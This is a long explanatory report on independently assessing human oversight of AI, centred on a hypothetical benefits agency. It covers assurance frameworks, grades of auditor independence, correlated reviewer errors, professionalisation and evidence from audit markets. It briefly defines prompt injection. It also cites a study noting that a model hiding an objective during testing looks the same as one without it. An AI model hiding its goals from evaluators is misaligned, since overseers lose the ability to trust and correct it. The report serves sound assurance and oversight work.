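The interview questions that Kim and colleagues tested are part of a larger framework from Carnegie Mellon University. They set five design requirements for third-party assurance. The assurance should examine both how a system is built and run and its outcomes, cover every stage and everyone involved, give assessors clear instructions, recommend concrete improvements, and have evidence that it is usable and effective. They cite earlier research showing that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lack even suggestive evidence that they are usable and effective.

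The assessor starts by identifying who fills each of the six roles in the interview protocol. A matrix lists each role's responsibilities at each stage, from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring it in operation, so the assessor knows which topics to cover in most depth with each person.

After the interviews, the assessor grades each topic as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, once for process and once for outcomes. The report ends with recommendations and one of four overall grades:

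1. The assessor had inadequate access.
2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but the assessor lacks evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice.

The lowest grade resembles an auditor's refusal to give an opinion, and the next resembles an adverse opinion. The top two grades split what an auditor might call a clean opinion, which gives a decent organisation a reason to improve. However, the framework weights its topics equally, which works poorly for human oversight because whether caseworkers catch wrongful suspensions should count for more than good documentation.

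In the trial at the private firm, an interviewee said that leaders had pushed for the document-tagging tool because the business wanted to show it was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. The team had not adequately consulted the intended users, and the tool's designer said they ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The tool failed in testing. In the trial at the public agency, a user of the housing-assistance tool wanted to know how the model affected people afterwards but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and knowledge was lost as people left.

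A test of the model alone would probably have missed these useful findings. But the trials can't show that the framework works better than an experienced auditor working without it. The researchers applied it themselves, and they used the first trial to help write the grading matrix they were testing. They also tried only half of what the framework is meant to do, because they did not collect the data, performance results or documents needed to assess outcomes. Nobody followed up to see whether either organisation improved.

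The researchers also interviewed six experts, three with backgrounds in large financial companies, two from a carmaker and one from a non-profit. Most found the framework comprehensive and expected professionals to learn it easily. One thought it was too high-level, and another warned that mistakes in applying it could be "quite severe" for a risky system. The experts' approval is weak evidence because they were reacting to a ten-minute presentation and the researchers had recruited them through professional contacts and referrals. Kim and colleagues call their results exploratory and call for long-term studies comparing teams with and without the framework.

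The framework covers human oversight, because assessors interview users and examine how the organisation monitors the system. But it has not yet measured how well anyone oversees a system in live use.

### SOC 2 combined with AIUC-1

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). According to Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, the offering pairs a SOC 2 examination of a company's controls with certification against AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents, and includes technical tests that assessors repeat every quarter. It is still being piloted, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. The SOC 2 criteria may also change, because the AICPA is taking comments on a revision until 15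 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026).

AIUC-1 certification seems to focus mainly on technical controls. When KPMG (2026) had one of its AI platforms certified, the platform went through more than 900 technical tests for problems such as hallucinations and prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI reads). Schellman lists some human elements in the standard, including reviews of flagged harmful outputs and formal approval processes. But in AIUC's example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund, human approval is only a "supplemental control" that organisations may select.

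An auditor could confirm that people reviewed flagged outputs and approved sensitive actions. Finding out how many bad outputs the reviewers caught would require an additional criterion and a different test.

The report may also not cover the benefits agency's own staff. If the agency's software supplier obtained the report, it would normally cover the supplier's controls. SOC 2 reports often list controls that customers must operate themselves, but the supplier's auditor does not test those. The caseworkers' review could therefore appear in the report as an untested assumption.

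### Agent Reliability Profiles

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard report, called a profile, for each AI agent that a financial institution uses. The proposal is a working draft from September 2026, and several of its contributors work with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Each profile contains a claim that the agent works reliably under stated conditions: its degree of autonomy, its setting, the kinds of action it takes and the controls on it.

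Each of the claim's four parts gets one of three assurance levels. At Level 1, the institution compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. The headline level is the lowest level given to any part. If a bank has independent tests for three parts but only its own documents for the agent's autonomy, its headline level is Level 1. Institutions must set minimum results in advance, and failing a safety minimum blocks the profile however well the agent performs on average.

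This approach examines human oversight in use more directly than the other two. If a bank claims that a person approves every material action, the approval logs must show that people take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. The assessor can also plant harmless wrong proposals to see whether people catch them. If people approve everything by reflex, the profile classifies the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

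Reclassifying the agent as more autonomous is honest, but it may not be enough. A bank might decide that it can tolerate the greater autonomy. But if the law or the benefits agency's own promise requires a person to decide on each suspension, reflexive approval is a failure however the agency classifies the system.

The levels grade the evidence and the independence of the tester, so a higher level does not mean that reviewers catch more errors. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established which patterns in approval logs show careful review, or whether reviewers' responses to planted proposals predict how they handle unusual real cases. They next plan to compile profiles for real deployments.

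### When a report stops being valid

Even if a conclusion about January to March is correct, a change at the agency in April can make it a poor guide to what caseworkers are doing now, which is what most readers want to know. The report should therefore list the changes after which readers should stop relying on it.

| Change | Why the old result may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The system makes different mistakes | A planted-error test with the new kinds of error |
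| New staff | New caseworkers may not recognise the system's weaknesses | A planted-error test that includes the new caseworkers |
| New workload | Caseworkers have less time for each case | The staffing calculation, then repeat reviews if time is short |
| New use | Different people are at risk from different errors | The whole assessment |

The agency should define these changes with numbers. For example, it could agree to a new test if a third of its caseworkers leave or if the average time per case falls by a fifth. Without such limits, it could replace the whole team over a year and claim that no single departure was significant.

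AIUC lists changes that should trigger a reassessment, including new models, prompts, data sources, permissions and intended uses, and changes to human-oversight controls. It generally prefers to repeat only the affected tests if the institution can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. Hsu and colleagues would void a profile after changes such as a new setting, a more consequential kind of action or the removal of a critical control. Neither list mentions staff turnover or changes in the time reviewers have for each case, although AIUC's entries on oversight and scale could cover them. An assessment of human oversight should list both among its first triggers.

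Reports also need an expiry date, because caseworkers can become less attentive without anyone recording a change. In Hsu and colleagues' examples, a profile lasts one month at most. Monthly planted-error tests would be expensive for the benefits agency and would soon become familiar to its staff. The agency could instead check the model version, staffing and review times every month and repeat the full test once a year, or sooner if a monthly check found a problem. Quarterly technical retests like those in the AICPA and AIUC offering would help detect changes in the AI system, but they would not show that a caseworker had stopped reading files.

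### Public reports and graded results

The AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports to customers and others who know enough to understand them. There are good reasons for confidentiality. A full report on the benefits agency could expose claimants' personal details, help fraudsters exploit weaknesses and reveal the planted errors. Staff may also speak more openly if the report will not be published.

A confidential report is of little use to a claimant who wants to know whether anyone properly reviewed their case. It also lets the agency quote only the favourable parts. Kim and colleagues worry that organisations will use assurance for show, and suggest studying whether regular publication would make them more accountable.

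A public agency should publish the assessment's scope, exclusions, criteria, raw counts and conclusion, along with its own reply. The test cases and exploitable weaknesses could go in a confidential annex for the regulator. A private company has a stronger case for keeping its methods secret, but if it advertises a favourable conclusion, it should publish at least the scope and limits of that conclusion.

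Choosing between a pass mark and grades is harder. A ministry can write a pass mark into a contract, and claimants can understand it easily. But if the pass mark is 80%, an agency that catches 81% of errors has little reason to improve, and one that catches 79% looks as bad as one that catches 20%. Grades preserve more information, though a label such as "intermediate" can make a dangerous failure seem acceptable.

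The agency could set a pass mark for each result that protects claimants from serious harm, and publish the measured rate and its margin of error alongside it. It should not combine the results into a single score, because quick answers to appeals don't make up for wrongful suspensions that nobody noticed.

### A sample conclusion

The repeat reviews from the agency's ordinary quarter gave only a wide range for the catch rate, but even the top of that range is well below 80%. The assessor can therefore give an adverse opinion without knowing the exact rate. The conclusion could read as follows:

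> In the assessor's opinion, with reasonable assurance, caseworkers' review of the 10,000 suspensions that version 4.2 recommended from 1 January to 31 March did not meet the agency's criterion of catching at least 80% of wrong recommendations. Caseworkers caught between 15% and 63% of them, and an estimated 131 claimants (between 35 and 335) wrongly lost payments as a result. Caseworkers reversed about 1% of correct recommendations, which met the separate criterion of no more than 5%. This conclusion does not cover people the system failed to flag, and readers should not apply it to later periods if the model, the caseworkers, their workload or the system's use has changed significantly.

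## What makes an assessor independent and competent

Readers of this conclusion can't repeat the assessor's work, so they have to trust that the assessor knew how to judge the caseworkers' review and was free to criticise it.

In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. They follow a September accord that calls for outsiders to assess whether the companies' safety controls work. Desai points out that the accord does not define who may do this, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai's firm sells such assessments and could gain from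 stricter rules, but the accord does leave these terms undefined.

### Grades of independence

People often treat independence as a yes-or-no property, but they disagree about where to draw the line. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, calls an assessor third-party only if they have no contract with the organisation they assess. By that definition, any assessor the benefits agency hires is a second party, however strict they are.

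*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, by Mohamed Chahine Ghanem and Baidaa Al-Bander, presents a scheme for grading independence in audits that involve AI agents. The scheme grades three things: who controls the auditor (P, for principal), whether the auditor and the audited system share AI components (S, for substrate), and whether someone could have altered the evidence undetected (E).

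| Grade | Who controls the auditor (P) | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system (S) | What the evidence consists of (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account of what it did |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | Logs that the provider controls |
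| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited one hires and pays | At most a cloud service | Signed records with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
| 3 | Someone whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access rights | No trained component, and the auditor gets the data by a separate route | Records with technical proof of which software produced them |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, because anyone who wants an undeserved good report needs to exploit only one weakness. For example, an audit would get a 0 if a regulator appointed the assessor (P = 3) but the assessor checked the agency's cases with the agency's own AI model (S = 0) and relied on the system's account of itself (E = 0).

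The assessment of the caseworkers would probably get a 1. The agency hires and pays the assessor, so P is 2. Specialists repeat the reviews by hand, so S can be 3 for those checks, as long as they don't get their data from the same faulty software. But the agency or its supplier could rewrite the logs, so E is 1.

The agency could raise the overall grade to 2 without changing its assessor. Each night it could sign the day's log and send an outside body a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. If anyone later changed an entry, the log would no longer match the hash. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the EU AI Act's logging rules don't require protection against tampering. The hash would not stop a supervisor from entering a false review.

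Some of the grades are debatable. Conformity assessment by a notified body gets a P of 3, which seems generous, since the Act lets the provider choose the notified body. But the rule for undisclosed components is sensible. If a supplier won't reveal which model its system uses, S can't be higher than 1.

### Reviewers who miss the same errors

Shared components matter more as assessors use AI in their own work. An assessor could have a language model read all 10,000 of the agency's files instead of paying specialists to read 300. But if the agency's system runs on the same model, both might misread the same payslip.

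Let p_A be the chance that the audited system misses an error, and p_B the chance that the assessor's tool misses it. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that the misses are unrelated. Then:

Chance that both miss = p_A × p_B + ρ × √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

Suppose each misses 20% of errors and ρ is 0.5:

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12

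If the misses were unrelated, the probability that both systems miss a misleading payslip would be 0.04. Out of 1,000 misleading payslips, the agency's system would misread 200. An assessor's tool with unrelated misses would catch 160 of these, while the one with correlated misses would catch only 80. Both tools miss 20% of misleading payslips, so the assessor could not tell them apart by testing each one alone.

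Adding reviewers who tend to miss the same problems helps little. If the misses of n reviewers have pairwise correlation ρ, the group is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. At ρ = 0.5, nine reviewers are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never brings the total above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes. Those judges scored AI outputs, so the correlation may be different in an audit.

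People share blind spots too. Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that 27 programs written independently to one specification failed together far more often than expected by chance. Similarly, two specialists who learned the benefit rules from the same trainer might overlook the same exception.

### What the grades leave out

A record that can't be forged can still mislead if it is incomplete. If the agency's software stops exporting its log after 9,000 rows, every exported row is genuine, but the last 1,000 decisions are missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require a separate statement of scope for each record on which the opinion depends. The statement covers whether the data collection finished, which population the record came from, and what the record excludes and why. It accompanies the grades but doesn't change them. Without it, the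 assessor may draw conclusions only about what the record contains.

The idea came from a company that verifies records and had used the scheme to grade its own work. Its software had read the content at 74 web addresses only up to a size limit, so its records of that content might have been incomplete even though nobody had tampered with them.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults different audits would catch. An outside firm that uses the audited system's own model family would catch and report 8.9% of the faults it is worst at finding. An internal team with a different model and well-protected records would catch and report 51.6%. These figures depend on parameters the researchers assumed rather than measured, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports a fault it has caught and a 90% chance that an outside firm does. They warn against quoting the results as detection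 rates for real systems. Their calculation also leaves out false alarms and anything human auditors find, so it can't show how well the agency's specialists would do.

The comparison is still a good reason to ask which tools an outside firm uses. Two audits with the same overall grade can also differ greatly, so a report should give all three grades. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who are academics, ask readers to consider the incentives of anyone who proposes such a framework and has an interest in the assurance market, including themselves.

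The P grade misses some conflicts of interest. A firm that designed the agency's review procedure last year would get the same grade, a 2, as a firm that had never worked there. Desai recommends that assessors disclose relevant commercial relationships before they start, and that someone independent review the quality of their work.

A stricter remedy is to ban assessors from giving advice, as the US defence department's cybersecurity programme does. *Assessor Experiences in CMMC Level 2 Certification Assessments* (Heuchert and Hastings, 2026) reports interviews with two lead assessors who work under this ban. Both described tension between the rules and what organisations wanted from them, including guidance. Two interviews can't show how common this tension is or how often assessors give in. The ban may also leave an organisation knowing that it failed but not how to fix the problem.

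The Carnegie Mellon framework expects assessors to recommend concrete improvements. At the agency, an assessor who did this and returned a year later would be judging their own advice. It seems better for the assessor to explain what failed and what evidence would show it was fixed, and for someone else to design the fix.

### The skills an assessment needs

An independent assessor can still be incompetent. Judging human oversight takes an unusual mix of skills, including expertise in human factors (the study of how people work with machines and procedures).

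| Skill | What the assessor needs it for | A mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Audit practice | Defining the population, tracing records to their source and deciding what the evidence supports | Accepting a review log that omits 60 suspensions |
| Experimental psychology or human factors | Designing planted-error tests and drills, and interpreting the results | Presenting the hit rate from a test full of errors as the rate in ordinary work |
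| Benefits work | Deciding whether a suspension was wrong and whether the caseworker could have known | Marking a caseworker down for correctly applying an obscure rule |
| AI engineering | Finding out which errors the system makes, what its logs record and whether the model has changed | Planting errors that the current model no longer makes |
| Law | Establishing what claimants are entitled to and which records the assessor may use | Failing to notice that a superficial review leaves a decision "solely automated" in law |

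Few people have all five skills, so the agency should look for a team. An experienced auditor could lead it, with a psychologist to design the tests and a lawyer for a few days. Desai similarly points out that neither auditors nor technical evaluators are automatically qualified to assess every aspect of an AI system.

Assessors are most likely to lack expertise in psychology. The 15 professionals and experts whom Groves and colleagues interviewed broadly agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management. An assessor could have all three without knowing how to measure whether a person notices errors. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) summarises research with the Alan Turing Institute on what AI auditors need. The summary adds knowledge of the sector and the ability to evaluate a system's wider effects on society,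 but it doesn't mention psychology either.

According to the same research, firms train their auditors in-house because the available courses are expensive and of little practical use, so a buyer can't rely on a course certificate. The agency could instead ask to see a planted-error test the firm has run, including the raw counts.

Expertise can also conflict with independence. The agency's former caseworkers may know its work best, but they could be reluctant to criticise old colleagues. A caseworker from another agency that applies the same rules would be a better choice.

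### What ISO/IEC 42006 regulates

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the closest thing to an official standard for AI auditors. It sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. In the UK, the national accreditation service, UKAS, would check the certification body, which would then check a bank or agency. UKAS was piloting this kind of accreditation when the government published its roadmap.

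Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the standard covers the certifier's impartiality, meaning who controls the auditor, but not shared AI components or altered evidence. A certifier could meet the standard and still check a client's records with the client's own AI model. Accreditation under the standard also would not show that a firm can run a planted-error test or tell a wrongful suspension from a lawful one.

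### Whether AI assurance should become a profession now

Accountants and doctors have qualifications, codes of conduct and bodies that can expel them, but almost anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. According to *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), Illinois now requires AI developers to be audited by a profession that does not exist.

Supporters of professionalisation argue that it would help buyers recognise good assessors. It could also help those assessors stay in business. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. A-LIGN sells audits, but its argument is sound, because if the benefits agency can't tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one, it will probably buy the cheaper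 one.

Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies. Its *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends that a professional body regularly check its members' skills, keep a public register, investigate complaints, publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases and remove members who break the rules. The body should also require members to carry insurance against claims of bad work, once insurers offer suitable policies.

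The main argument against doing all this now is that nobody has settled what an AI assessor should know. The UK government thought certifying or registering individuals was the most promising way to raise quality in the near term, but that creating a regulated body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature". It also judged the market too immature for certifying firms' methods or accrediting the firms themselves to deliver their full benefits. Certifying a method could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and would make the method harder to update.

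The practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed had similar doubts. They supported certification but disagreed about who should provide it, and some thought that, in practice, standards limit what an assessment can examine. The paper concludes that certification is "not a silver bullet" and recommends separate tracks for different specialisms.

The UK has started with voluntary measures. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium, initially for one year, to write a code of ethics and a skills framework and to map the information assessors need. Most of its members have a stake in the outcome. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium, and its chief executive wants the work to result in registrations and certifications (BCS, *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*). In September BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, called on the AI industry to "professionalise"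 (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). Other members include the British Standards Institution, which sells AI testing services, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which co-published *Going pro?*.

Parts of a profession could begin before anyone agrees on a full syllabus. A public register, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a complaints procedure require agreement about conduct more than about technique. Some techniques are settled enough to test candidates on. An assessor who doesn't know that finding no failures in 59 files can't support a claimed failure rate below 1% should not sign opinions. A single general certificate seems premature, because it could lead people to assume that its holder can test overseers when the holder never had to demonstrate that skill.

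### How far assessors agree

If two competent assessors would reach different verdicts on the same agency, the verdict depends as much on the assessor as on the caseworkers. Therrien and Hastings surveyed cybersecurity assessors, who disagreed widely about how much of the same organisation to examine. Heuchert and Hastings attribute much of this variation to the assessors' own judgements of how risky the situation was and how complex the organisation seemed. Some variation of this kind is reasonable, since a riskier case deserves more work, but readers need to know that another competent assessor would reach the same finding.

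Simple agreement rates can make assessors look more consistent than they are. Suppose two assessors examine the same 100 reviews, and each decides that ten of them failed, but only five reviews are on both lists. They agree on 90 of the 100. If each had picked ten at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

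A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These assessors agree on 90% of reviews but on only half of the failures each of them found.

Shared training would probably raise kappa, but it could also raise ρ, because assessors who learn the same method may miss the same things. A regulator could check for both problems with a planted-error test, giving several firms the same anonymised files with errors that experts had confirmed in advance. The test would show how often the firms agree and how often they are right, and the regulator could publish the results by firm.

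### What an assessor must be able to see

The UK government lists information that assessors may need, including the system's intended limits, its inputs and outputs, its algorithm, records of monitoring and changes, and documents on how the organisation manages it. To assess oversight at the benefits agency, assessors would also need to know what caseworkers saw, how much time they had and how managers judged them. They would also need to speak to caseworkers without a manager present.

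Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, distinguish several levels of access to an AI system: testing only its behaviour, reading documents about it, seeing part of its inner workings and examining them fully. They compared seven laws and other governance texts with the access that outside evaluators usually get, and found that each text relied on at least some claims that evaluators could not routinely verify. The gap between the claims and the access needed to verify them was widest for claims that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model that hides an objective during testing can produce the same results as one that has none.

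The comparison rests partly on its authors' judgement of what access is normal, and it mostly concerns advanced general-purpose models. Assessing the caseworkers' review is easier because the assessor needs to know which recommendations were wrong and what people did about them, which case files, logs and tests can usually show without examining the model's internals. Deeper access would mainly help the assessor find rare errors worth planting.

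The agency might still withhold embarrassing records, and its software supplier might refuse access, citing trade secrets. The agency can't share what it has no right to see, so it should write the assessor's access into the contract when it buys the system. Caseworkers may decline to be interviewed, and the assessor should respect that but report how many declined.

Organisations also have more ordinary reasons to refuse access. The UK government found that some fear exposing private data or security weaknesses, and that others have never stored the information in a usable form. Assessors can sometimes run tests on confidential material inside a secure environment, without taking the data away. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted this for AI evaluations. The only way to avoid missing records is to plan ahead.

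The assessor's report should state who refused which requests and which conclusions the refusals affected. An assessor with only a contract may be able to do no more in response than withhold an opinion, which is why Ghanem and Al-Bander reserve their highest P grade for assessors with enforceable access rights.

### Protecting assessors who report bad news

An assessor who finds a serious failure may face pressure to narrow the scope or soften the wording. To reduce this pressure, the contract should bar the agency from ending the work or withholding the fee because of a finding, and allow the assessor to warn a regulator if claimants face serious and immediate harm. Ghanem and Al-Bander would also require that a named person, never an AI system, sign the opinion and have the authority to withhold it.

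Pressure can also come from inside the assessor's firm. A junior assessor might find that the caseworkers missed most errors, and a partner who wants to keep the client might remove the finding. Partnership on AI recommends complaints and whistleblower procedures for such cases. It also suggests that members' agreements could let the body that oversees them see client information. Without such a term, a firm could use client confidentiality to block an investigation into its conduct.

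The assessor should also send the report to someone other than the managers it criticises, such as the agency's board and the ministry. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) points out that an audit only produces information for others to act on, and a manager whose bonus depends on the number of suspensions has little reason to act on it. Even with these protections, a firm that hopes the agency will hire it again next year has a reason to soften its criticism.

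## Who buys assessments, who pays, and what earlier audit markets achieved

That pressure exists because the organisation under assessment usually chooses and pays the assessor. Claimants have the most to lose if the caseworkers' review fails, but they can't afford to hire an assessor. Some other possible buyers want an accurate report, while others just want a favourable certificate.

### Who would pay, and for what

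*Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), by the DRCF, a group of UK regulators, reports on interviews with firms that sell AI assurance. Many said their clients bought it mainly for reputation, although foreign laws such as the EU AI Act were becoming more important. A client that buys for reputation wants something it can show to others, so a certificate may be enough.

A law can quickly create demand for assessments, but only for whatever meets its requirements. If the benefits agency had to commission an assessment every year and any signed report would do, it would have little reason to pay for a planted-error test. Lawmakers might want an accurate assessment, but the agency would choose which one to buy.

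Public procurement could work better. A ministry that buys an AI service for its agencies may have to compensate people whose payments are wrongly stopped, so it has a reason to want an accurate report. But the official who runs the tender mainly needs a document that makes bids easy to compare. The tender also comes too early to assess effectiveness, because nobody has yet reviewed a case with the new system. The ministry could instead hold back part of the supplier's fee until an assessor has examined the first six months of use.

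Corporate buyers have similarly mixed motives. An insurer that outsources its claims handling will want to know about errors that could cost it money, while its purchasing department may only check that a certificate is on file. Having the supplier commission one report for all its customers, as with SOC 2, saves money but lets the supplier decide what the report covers.

A company that sells liability insurance for AI has its own money at stake, so it should want accurate information about the risks it covers. But those are not always the risks that matter most to claimants. For example, a wrongful suspension costs the insurer nothing if nobody challenges it. The insurer could also raise the premium or exclude AI from the policy instead of paying for an assessment.

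Investors seem interested in responsible AI but poorly equipped to assess it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners, 73% of whom agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices are likely to do better financially. Only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small, and investors who see a financial benefit in responsible AI may still be unwilling to pay for an assessment.

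Fear of liability can increase demand for assessments, because an organisation might want a good report to show a court, or reduce it, because a bad report could help the other side. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their existing bias audits under legal privilege, which generally keeps such advice out of court. A private review may lead employers to fix problems, but it doesn't help a rejected applicant find out what went wrong.

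### What the market figures count

The UK government estimates that more than 524 companies operated in the UK's AI assurance market in 2024, employing about 12,500 people and contributing £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of what they produced minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it). The government projects that the market's gross value added could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to widespread AI adoption. That would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years, so the projection is better read as a hopeful scenario than a forecast.

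These figures cover far more than independent assessment. The government defines AI assurance as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy AI systems are, and it counts work by the firms that develop or deploy them. It says third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. In the same document, it mentions an estimate of 161 UK-based assurance firms but doesn't explain how this relates to the 524.

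Nobody has published a figure for how much of this work tests whether people catch an AI system's errors in live use. DRCF describes services that assess governance, accuracy, risk, and ethical issues such as bias. Some of these assessments may cover human oversight, but a firm could do all of them without testing any overseers. The £1.01 billion is therefore not evidence that a market for effectiveness assessments exists.

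The figures also don't measure quality, which the government calls "currently unclear". It cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

### Why careful assessors could lose business

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that AI is a "market for lemons", a term the economist George Akerlof took from American slang for bad used cars. If buyers can't distinguish trustworthy AI systems from badly made ones with the same marketing, they won't pay extra for trustworthiness. They propose independent certification, but buyers may be no better at judging certificates than at judging the systems themselves.

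Suppose a thorough assessment costs €40,000 and is worth €50,000 to a ministry, while a superficial one costs €4,000 and is worth €5,000. If the ministry can't tell them apart and believes that half are thorough, it will pay at most the average value of €27,500, which is too little to cover the cost of a thorough assessment. As careful firms leave, the price falls towards €5,000, and only superficial assessments remain. With these figures, careful firms can survive only if buyers believe that at least 78% of assessments are thorough.

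Unlike a used-car buyer, who wants a good car, the benefits agency might prefer a bad assessment if it is favourable. Letting the agency choose its assessor therefore makes the problem worse, even if every assessor is honest. Suppose the caseworkers' review deserves to fail, but each assessor has a 30% chance of passing it by mistake. If the agency can quietly hire three assessors and publish only the most favourable result, its chance of getting a pass rises to 66% (1 − 0.7³), assuming the assessors' mistakes are independent. With five assessors, it rises to 83%.

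Buyers can spot some bad assessments by their low price. At the agency, repeating 300 reviews and checking the cases for a planted-error test would take specialists about 233 hours. At €60 an hour, that comes to about €14,000, not including designing the test or writing the report. A firm that offers all this for €5,000 probably won't do all the work. A high price is little evidence of a good assessment, however, because a careless firm can charge one too.

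### Environmental audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix such a market comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution during three visits a year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who also reported to the state regulator.

The system had several safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed inaccurate reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Collecting and analysing the samples properly would have cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

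Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, they randomly chose 233 for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
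2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a few weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit in 29% of cases, and suspiciously many readings were just below the limit. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

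About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that those under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They faced the greatest risk from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. When the researchers compared each firm's reports under the two sets, they found that firms reported more truthfully when the plant no longer chose or paid them and someone might check their work. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Gujarat's auditors were already certified, so qualifications alone may not make AI auditors reliable.

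The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three together. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped separately. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, if nobody checked the readings, a plant could easily undo the effect of a higher fee with a bribe, and a randomly assigned auditor could not do the work properly for a fee below its cost. The results come from small and medium-sized plants in one state, and they caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

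### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require independent audits of commercial AI hiring tools. An employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for race and sex bias each year, and must post a summary of the results online. The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. US regulators treat ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum and doesn't require an employer to stop using a biased tool.

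The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for example if the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that its managers make the real decisions, which is the kind of claim an effectiveness assessment would test.

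Few employers posted audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the documents that 391 employers might have had to publish, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. The study could not show how many employers broke the law, because an employer without an audit might not use AI in hiring or might have decided that its tool was exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

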